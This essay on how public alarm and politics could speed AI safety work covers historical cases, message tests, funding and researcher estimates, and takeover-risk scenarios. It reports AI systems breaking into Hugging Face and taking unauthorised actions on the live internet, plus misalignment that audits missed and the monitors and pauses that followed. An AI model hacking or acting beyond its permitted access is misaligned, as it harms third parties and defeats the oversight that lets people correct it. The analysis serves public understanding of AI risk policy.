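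In several of these cases, action also required little sacrifice from the public. Shoppers could replace a spray can with a roll-on, and taxpayers hardly noticed what the research boom after Sputnik cost. Climate policy required more, and although it brought research money early, emission cuts came late. Germany's nuclear phase-out was expensive, but the burden came through electricity markets and air pollution, and few voters could trace it to the policy.

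Identifiable victims mattered less than one might expect. Governments acted on ozone loss and GM crops when neither had any, while people with AIDS waited two years for the first extra money. AIDS patients mattered more later, when they kept the research budget from declining. Rivalry between states had no consistent effect either. It sped up action when Americans wanted more of something, as with spending after Sputnik, but delayed it when they wanted less, as with the nuclear test ban.

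How quickly action followed depended mainly on who had to agree. Governments acting alone took between a few days and four years. The nuclear and climate treaties took eight or nine years, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the paper that started the ozone alarm. A national law requiring AI companies to test their models would need only one government. A halt binding both the United States and China would need two rivals to agree, and such agreements have taken much longer.

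### The selection problem and Harrison's estimates

People remember these ten cases largely because they led to action. Few historians write about public alarm that changed nothing. Around 2000, for example, many British parents campaigned against mobile-phone masts near schools. The government and the phone companies paid for research, but the masts stayed, and most people have forgotten the campaign. Famous cases can show how public alarm leads to action, but they exaggerate how often it does.

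A similar problem affects Harrison's survey of restrained technologies, *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?* The title's question comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argued in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread in the end. Harrison replied that they can still be held back for years. The Ottoman Empire, for instance, did without a printing press until 1727. He also thought electricity was the wrong comparison for AI, because individual tinkerers developed it, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI amid competition between states.

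Harrison therefore looked for technologies with similar commercial and strategic forces behind them and similar reasons for restraint. He also required a protest movement that might have made a difference, so his cases can't show how often protest fails. For each outcome he estimated how much protest had raised its probability, in percentage points. "Protest" included open letters and other public advocacy. His estimates, apart from those for the nuclear freeze, were these:

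| Outcome | What protest added |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
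| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international controls on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth. In 2021 the team planned to test its balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people there, sent an open letter demanding that the team cancel the flight, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put it on hold. The timing suggests that the letter had a strong influence. In the SPICE case, engineers on the project had also applied for a patent on a similar balloon, and the lead scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling.

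The highest estimate is the least convincing. Harrison credited the campaign group Extinction Rebellion with bringing forward Britain's net zero target by one to three years, but the government had asked for advice on that target before the group's first large protests. All the estimates are rough, so their order is more useful than the numbers. Protest seems to have made the most difference where a university or a single group of governments could concede, and the least where the outcome also depended on foreign powers. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, but American money and technical help did more than the protests to remove the weapons.

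Harrison inferred that protest has the most influence while a technology is young and still in universities. He thought the best time for protest about AI might have been the 2010s.

### Why public behaviour can change suddenly

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) explained how two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. His model covers choices between two actions, such as whether or not to join a strike, when the advantages or drawbacks of each depend on how many other people choose it. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

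Suppose there are 100 people in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs at least two people to be rioting already.

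In general, the share of people acting at one moment determines the share acting at the next:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part. Granovetter mainly concluded that a crowd's behaviour is a poor guide to what its members want. A newspaper would report a radical mob in the first square and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people were the same in both.

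His model takes people's preferences as given and says nothing about how they form. He did not test it on real crowds, and the famous example depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption by giving each person a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. In some of their simulations, Macy and Evtushenko set m at 0.2, which gives a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one other person acting a 45 per cent chance of joining anyway. The stalled crowd has two such people, so the riot will probably get past the gap. Adding chance to individual decisions in this way removed most of the unpredictability in their simulations, and the effect was stronger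 in larger groups. In a whole country, the absence of one bold person should therefore matter much less than the number of people who are almost ready to act.

The economist Timur Kuran added that people may hide what they want. People who hate a dictatorship will praise it in public while that seems safer, and their praise makes it look popular. A small event can then reveal how many people are pretending, and each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

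Hidden preferences are hard to measure until people reveal them, so Kuran's account explains revolutions better than it predicts them. It also fits American attitudes to AI poorly, since most Americans already tell pollsters they want development to slow down. Hidden views are more likely among company staff and officials with careers to protect. But pluralistic ignorance doesn't require fear, so people may still underestimate how many others agree with them, as the 125-country survey found for climate change.

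In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to change a group's habits. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members each chose a name for the face in a photograph. They earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on a single name.

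The researchers then added people who always used a different name. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, most members switched, and in one comparison a single extra person was enough to change the result. Earlier theories had put the tipping point anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent.

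Centola and colleagues warned that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point rises when people remember more of their past interactions. The volunteers also had no attachment to the first name and received money for matching their partners, whereas nobody pays citizens to agree about AI. The result applies more readily to a professional norm, such as whether engineers find it embarrassing to discuss catastrophic risk, than to a law that powerful companies oppose.

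In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola argued that campaigners whose numbers are just below the tipping point see little effect, can't tell how close they are, and tend to give up. The experiment does not locate that point precisely, because the largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that none had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at the peak, a figure campaigners often quote. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The million who gathered in Central Park in 1982 were about 0.4 per cent of Americans, and the marches about extinction from AI have drawn a few hundred people.

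The campaigns Chenoweth studied aimed to overthrow a government or win independence, not to change how a government regulated an industry. Chenoweth later identified two that failed despite involving more than 3.5 per cent of the population, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a law. Many campaigns succeeded with far fewer people. Movements that can attract millions usually have other strengths, and those strengths, rather than the turnout itself, may explain their success.

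### How AI compares

AI has caused visible harm, but mostly not the kind that AI safety work is meant to prevent. In late August 2025, newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine, an American teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, were suing OpenAI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) observed that online searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until then, despite the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. The Hugging Face break-in was much closer to what AI safety researchers mainly fear, but its victims were companies, and few people can picture the damage. Nobody has yet died because a frontier system escaped control, so there is no group like the AIDS patients to demand a remedy.

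People can easily find someone to blame for AI because a handful of well-known companies build frontier systems, whereas almost everyone contributes to climate change. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, says many people see AI executives as powerful men who answer to almost nobody. Anger at AI companies can lead to many different demands, including higher taxes and bans on data centres, but not necessarily to demands for safety testing.

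No company has a safer product that could replace frontier AI, whereas DuPont had replacements for CFCs. Harrison thought this would make AI companies much less willing than chemical companies to accept a phase-out. Users would lose less than the companies if governments halted the training of more powerful models, because they could keep the models they already had and would miss only future improvements. More funding for safety research would require even less sacrifice from users, and is the measure that most resembles the response to Sputnik.

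AI's daily usefulness still makes restriction harder than it was for GM crops, which offered European shoppers almost no benefit. *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), an article by the research group Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence, described people as more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. American polls from that year suggest otherwise, with about half the public already more concerned than excited. But people can worry about a technology and keep using it, as Americans did with refrigerators that contained CFCs.

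Rivalry with China is probably the largest obstacle to a moratorium. The usual argument is that each country will keep racing whatever the other does, because stopping alone would give the other the lead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to show when this would be false. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important mental work. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would harm both. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control would be.

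| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be so bad that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the other's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe, most often when the two are level |

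In a simplified example, a state is certain to finish first if it races and gets nothing if it pauses. If it values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophic loss of control at −C, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. The state would therefore pause only if C were greater than about 5.7, meaning that it considered losing control nearly six times as bad as a safe win was good. In the full model, a pause becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

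Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and polls to argue that governments' estimate of the danger is rising. Public concern could raise it further, but the polls are mainly American, and evidence of growing concern in China is lacking. If alarm grew only in the United States, the result might be what they call subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower races. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its model also assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, and it omits how each state would check on the other. That problem delayed the test ban for years, and it would be harder to tell what a data centre is computing than to detect an explosion in the atmosphere.

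Partisanship is a smaller obstacle so far. Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, but many voters in both parties want it to slow down, and politicians from both have attacked AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while both sides cared about children's safety. AI safety could quickly become partisan, as vaccines did, if one party made it its own cause.

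The AI industry has plenty of money to spend on politics, and this money threatens safety measures most while few people vote on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the industry's political committees to those of the cryptocurrency industry, which had already spent heavily to elect friendly legislators. They also cite research suggesting that when the public gives an issue low priority, insiders and institutions mostly decide the outcome, and lobbying works best. But the biotechnology industry's lobbying did not save GM crops in Europe, and supporters of AI safety roughly matched their opponents' spending in the 2026 midterms.

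If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, as many of the experts who advise donors expect, there may still be time for a national law or a research programme, but a treaty that took as long as the test ban would come too late. Governments might move faster this time, particularly after a frightening event, but they would need to have drafted the terms beforehand.

### Testing messages about AI risk

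Campaigners disagree about whether to warn the public of extinction or talk about more familiar harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

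Jobs came first and children second, with the three messages about children scoring most consistently. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract says it did worst in every demographic group, but the results section puts it fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest, though they did not test this, that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

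This method compares messages without measuring how persuasive any of them is, so all of the themes might move many people, or none might. Choosing a message in an online survey also takes much less effort than writing to a legislator. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The Seismic Foundation and its partners also designed and ran the test to guide their own campaigns.

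Even a successful campaign about jobs might do little for AI safety work. A government could respond with retraining and unemployment benefits, and leave frontier models untested. Campaigners who had used fallout to argue for disarmament faced the same problem after the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned atmospheric tests but did not require cuts to nuclear arsenals.

The argument about extinction is more persuasive to an audience that has chosen to listen. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote on superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for another 35, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and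 Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
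|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But 61 per cent of people did not change their probability estimate, and the fall among experts came from only two people.

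The audience of about 180 was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and they already put the danger far higher than AI researchers did in a 2023 survey, where the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. Half of them either missed one of the Harvard surveys or could not be matched across them. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker believed. It also did not check whether the changes lasted beyond the evening. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, as Kestin and Soares disclose.

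The two studies are compatible. Most people may skip a single sentence about extinction but take the idea seriously after an hour of discussion, at least if they were curious enough to come. Someone who had handed out leaflets for Pause AI reported something similar in the discussion of *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (Ruthenis, 2025), a blog post on how to persuade the public of existential risk. They estimated roughly that a quarter to a half of passers-by were open to the argument about extinction. Most of the others did not object to it but paid more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes.

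### Whether to organise before a crisis

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about whether small groups should protest before most people know about the issue. Defenders of early protest said that an incident can lead to large demonstrations only if someone is ready to organise them. One gave the example of Germany, where an established environmental movement brought huge crowds into the streets after Fukushima, while little happened in many other countries. Waging Nonviolence likewise argues that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements. A small protest can also recruit members, teach organisers their job and make a subject easier to discuss.

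Ruthenis worried that small protests would do harm. People who first encounter the cause through a few dozen protesters shouting about extinction might dismiss them as "crazy fringe protestors" and ignore better arguments later. He thought campaigners should first make the public aware of the problem, because a protest can grow only from feelings people already have. In the discussion, a veteran of German protests and campaigns for internet freedom added that some large movements had started large, without a long series of small events beforehand, and doubted that a group that had stayed the same size for many months would suddenly grow. Pause AI's protests in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40 people.

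Defenders replied that those movements had relied on older ones. For instance, the mass protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart followed decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. Defenders also asked for evidence that small protests put people off, and the critics had little beyond their own impressions. There is also little evidence that small protests help. *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, by a donor to Pause AI who reviewed the research on protest, reports fairly good evidence that peaceful nationwide protests help their cause but no good evidence about small ones.

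The historical cases support preparing early, though people had often prepared a bill or a body of research rather than a march. Waiting for a crisis also risks leaving too little time to act.

The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of the two kinds of preparation. It did not obviously make Pause AI's marches larger, but it gave supporters of California's SB 53, which was already law, a new argument for it.

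## What a broad shift would do to the pace of AI safety work

Most Americans already want AI development to slow down, so a further shift would mean many more people caring enough about AI risk to vote, donate or choose a job with it in mind. Funding for safety work would then probably increase first, and the number of trained researchers much later. Several extra years would help the work most, but public pressure in one country could not secure them alone.

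The table gives rough estimates for each route by which public attitudes could affect safety work. The estimates assume that salience rises sharply in the United States and a few other democracies but not in China, and they draw on the historical cases and the field's current size.

| Route | What a broad shift might add | How soon | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Government safety budgets several times larger | 1–2 years | Too few people to choose and supervise projects |
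| People | About a fifth more technical researchers at first, and a growing lead after that | 2 years | Training and supervision |
| Rules | Compulsory testing and audits in one country | 1–4 years | Weak enforcement, and tests that miss the danger |
| Time, through company pauses | Weeks or months | Weeks | Competition between companies |
| Time, through a treaty | Years | 8 years or more, judging by past treaties | China must agree |

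### Money would come first

Governments put some money into AI safety during the first wave of concern about AI. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which has since had about £66 million a year. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The American budget was about half of 1 per cent of the $1.85 billion that 13 private funders expected to give in 2026. Even the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act would be about a twentieth of that total.

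Public alarm as great as that over AIDS would raise far more money. The NIH spent $741 million on AIDS research in 1990, nine years after the first reports, or about $1.8 billion at today's prices. Private donors already expect to give AI safety about that much, so a government programme as large as the one for AIDS would roughly double the field's outside funding, but the field is short of people to spend the money it has.

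When research funding rises, the amount of research rises by less. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee compared American government spending on research with what scientists and engineers earned. Salaries take up most research budgets and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so a significant part of any increase went into higher pay for existing researchers. The effect was strongest in specialities that defence programmes wanted, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. For example, if a field's wage bill doubles and pay rises by 25 per cent, the field can employ only 60 per cent more researchers.

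AI safety may avoid part of this problem, because the field is tiny and many software engineers could move into it. But AI companies already pay those engineers very well, and safety organisations have to offer something comparable. If higher pay drew some of them away from making AI more capable, it would also slow frontier AI a little. Goolsbee counted such moves as a drawback, because they take people from other useful research. Funding for computing power has less of this problem, because safety researchers buy too little computing power to affect its price.

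A surge of money can also do harm when it ends. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the doubling of the whole NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Universities hired staff and trained more young scientists. Congress then stopped raising the budget, and inflation reduced its value just as the new researchers were applying for grants of their own. The share of applications for research project grants that succeeded fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2006. Researchers at the start of their careers suffered most. Freeman and Van Reenen advised governments to aim for growth they could sustain instead of rushing to double a budget.

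That advice is hard to follow during a scare, when legislators want to act at once and may have lost interest three years later. Private funders have more freedom because they can accept money while concern is high and spread the grants over a decade, which would protect the people hired with those grants from a later drop in funding.

### How many more researchers

This illustration, which is not a forecast, shows how a broad shift could affect the workforce. About 600 people did technical safety work in 2025. If their number grows by 26 per cent a year, it reaches about 950 in 2027 and 1,200 in 2028. Now suppose that public concern doubles recruitment in 2027, and that recruits train for a year before they count as researchers. The field still has about 950 researchers in 2027, but it then gains about 500 instead of 250 and reaches about 1,450 in 2028. The table continues the calculation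 for two more years.

| Year | Growth of 26% a year | Recruitment doubled from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 600 | 600 |
| 2026 | 760 | 760 |
| 2027 | 950 | 950 |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 1,450 |
| 2029 | 1,510 | 2,200 |
| 2030 | 1,910 | 3,350 |

Doubling recruitment adds only a fifth to the workforce in 2028 but three-quarters by 2030. The benefit of a broad shift therefore depends heavily on whether very powerful AI arrives in two years or in five, and on whether public concern lasts long enough to keep recruitment high.

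The starting figures are uncertain too. The 26 per cent rate is just the annual growth implied by a rise from 300 technical workers in 2022 to 600 in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a rate of 21 per cent to its own data, which would give about 1,060 researchers in 2028, or 1,250 with doubled recruitment. One reader of that analysis estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on AI, and only something like doubled recruitment would reverse the trend.

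Nobody knows how many researchers would be enough. Another comment on the analysis says that about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which suggests that a few thousand capable people can solve a major technical problem. Those figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with a web search. Researchers on both projects also knew more or less what they had to produce, whereas alignment researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like.

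More applicants would not double recruitment by themselves, since the main fellowships already turn away nearly everyone who applies. Organisations would need to create more places, and existing staff would have to supervise the trainees. In the illustration, 950 researchers take on 500 trainees in a single year, or about one trainee for every two researchers. A year of training is also optimistic for anyone expected to lead a project. Research on the pivot penalty found that scientists who change subject tend to do less influential work at first, so the extra 250 people in 2028 would probably contribute less than 250 established researchers would.

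### What automation changes

AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the research. Suppose that writing code and running experiments take up 60 per cent of a safety researcher's week, and that AI agents take over all of it. The researcher could then finish two and a half times as many projects, a far larger gain than any recruitment drive could bring by 2028. Progress would depend on the remaining 40 per cent of the work, which is choosing questions and judging whether the answers are right. Experienced researchers would become even more valuable, and beginners, who have traditionally learned by writing the code, might become less so.

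The main dispute is over judging the answers people reach with AI help. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nate Soares, who expects that people who work with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion would be that no method like today's can safely produce superintelligence, and he doubts people would listen to it. His objection applies least to tasks with a clear test of success, such as finding security flaws, and most to judging whether a very capable system has the goals it appears to have.

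If automation works, it changes which of the four routes matter most. Extra recruits become less important. Computing power becomes more important because agents need it to run, and time becomes more important because agents are most useful when they are nearly as capable as the systems people fear. A delay of a few months at that stage could allow more safety research than a delay of several years today. Automation would do little to help legislators or rival governments reach an agreement.

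### What rules could require

A law could redirect resources that donors cannot, above all the computing power inside AI companies. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, suggested several possible rules for American developers. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the group's work, lists them. One would reserve perhaps 25 per cent of a company's computing power for safety work that outsiders can inspect. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies used about half their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing that to around 10 per cent.

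These proposals have no prospect of passing quickly, and the group calls them tentative, but they show how much more a law could deliver than a rise in donations. Companies would still need people who could design experiments worth running on those computers, and some would probably relabel ordinary product testing as safety work to meet the quota.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act showed that even a modest state law can take a year to recover from a veto or to come into force. A federal law would probably take longer, although an alarming event could shorten the wait. Once passed, a law may still be poorly enforced. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warns that companies could plainly break the European Union's AI Act without facing meaningful penalties, and says this has already happened with the EU's law on social media.

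Compulsory testing can also turn into box-ticking, where companies learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The incidents of 2026 show how this could happen even when the testing is honest. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. A law requiring those audits would have let the same models through. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model goes out of bounds to solve it. A regulator would need the power to update its tests in the same way, and staff skilled enough to know when to do so.

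### The company pauses of 2026

Companies can slow down much faster than legislators can force them to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause on 18 August, five weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the company also introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Many tasks involving Astra, its newest family of models, stayed on hold longer while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

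After it disclosed three break-ins in July, Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also halted its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OODA Loop reported at the start of September that most of this training had resumed, but some of the riskiest exercises were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

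Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers who normally worked on the early stages of training took on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet certain security standards. The 150 engineers alone equal a quarter of McAleese's estimate for the whole technical safety field in 2025, although most of them presumably worked on ordinary computer security rather than alignment.

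The timing suggests that public mood did not cause these decisions. The share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI hardly changed between March and September. Gizmodo reported that the transfer of engineers began in early April, about when Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking abilities. That was more than three months before the Hugging Face break-in. The training pauses came soon after specific incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one on 4 August, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its closed test environments, and OpenAI said that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability.

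Companies have reason to present such decisions as purely technical, so their accounts do not rule out outside influence. Executives may have feared that another break-in would bring lawsuits or harsher rules, and that fear is stronger when the public already distrusts them. Their employees' opinions may have mattered more. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI development.

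The pauses also had drawbacks for safety research. Anthropic temporarily stopped testing whether unreleased models can hack, which is itself safety work. It also put its security drive ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. OpenAI's pause coincided with the loss of several senior people, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

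Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause. She argued that pacing AI means giving companies enough time, voluntarily or by requirement, to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios noted that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors every week, so Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

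A short slowdown across the industry can add as much safety research as a recruitment drive. In the illustration, doubling recruitment in 2027 adds 250 researchers in 2028, who do 250 researcher-years of work that year. A three-month delay would give the 1,200 researchers the field would have anyway another 300 researcher-years before AI reached any given level. The two are not fully interchangeable, because some research has to happen in sequence and new recruits keep contributing in later years. But delay still looks better in this comparison, particularly because the people who gain the time already know the work. A two-week pause at one company would add far less, even if its competitors had stopped too.

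### Estimates of what political will is worth

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, tried to quantify the value of political will. He described five levels of effort and estimated the risk that AI systems would take control from people under some of them. He put the risk at 7 per cent for the highest level, in which strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years for safety work. His estimate was 45 per cent for a level close to today's, in which a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and 75 per cent for the lowest, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

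Greenblatt has since become less hopeful about cooperation. In July 2026 he and five colleagues published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. His figure for the cooperative plan is now about 19 per cent, while his figure for racing ahead remains 45. By his estimates, political will could therefore lower the figure by at most 26 percentage points, down from 38 nine months earlier.

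Eli Lifland, another of the six, compared the plans in more detail. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them, with the chance of avoiding takeover converted to the risk of takeover. The last column shows the range of estimates from five of the authors for how likely each plan is to happen. "Length of the transition" means the time between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that can take over.

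| Plan | Length of the transition | Risk of takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The United States and China slow down and check on each other | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: The United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation buys some time | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
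| D: Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

By Lifland's figures, American regulation alone would reduce the risk by 20 points compared with a race, about two-fifths of the 47-point reduction from the best plan, an agreement with China. Sabotaging Chinese projects would reduce the risk slightly more than regulation alone, but the authors think it carries a high risk of war. The reductions differ partly because the plans allow different amounts of safety work. The project estimates that researchers would have about 200 person-years in a race and a million under the agreement, which lasts longer and employs far more people.

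All of these numbers are personal judgements, and no data can test them yet. Lifland says he is not at all confident in his precise figures. The authors also disagree widely about how risky racing ahead would be, and Kokotajlo thinks it would end in takeover 90 per cent of the time. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to the agreement would lower the overall risk by 2.6 points on Greenblatt's figures and by at least six on Kokotajlo's. Someone who considers superintelligence unlikely would see no benefit. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for instance, finds the scenario implausible and does not share the assumption that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

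Greenblatt also disagrees with Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, about whose minds need to change. He thinks the risk would be only about 20 per cent if the leading company used part of its lead to work on safety, nearly as low as his figure for a treaty. They put the risk in that case at roughly 70 per cent. The estimates may rest on somewhat different assumptions, but Greenblatt's view is consistent with his advice in 2025 to focus on what company staff and leaders do. If he is right, the attitudes of a few thousand employees could matter more than those of millions of voters.

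### Whether will or knowledge is the bottleneck

The essay on political will makes the fullest case that a lack of political will holds back AI safety more than a lack of scientific progress does. Its author, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, points out that AI companies do not follow good practices that already exist. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety practices, gives Anthropic the highest overall score, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its competitors would score 59 per cent without any new discoveries. Governments have been slow too. The United States still does not require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned the idea.

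Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom the essay quotes, once expected that solving misalignment would require deep new insights. He now thinks developers know of roughly 40 fairly easy measures that would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

According to the essay, policymakers fail to act because most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By mid-2026, forty members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and that number was doubling about every five and a half months. But the author counted only about three who were making some personal sacrifice to push for safety. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, and 84 of them were with industry. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers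 for every advocate, and the author wants the numbers to be closer to equal.

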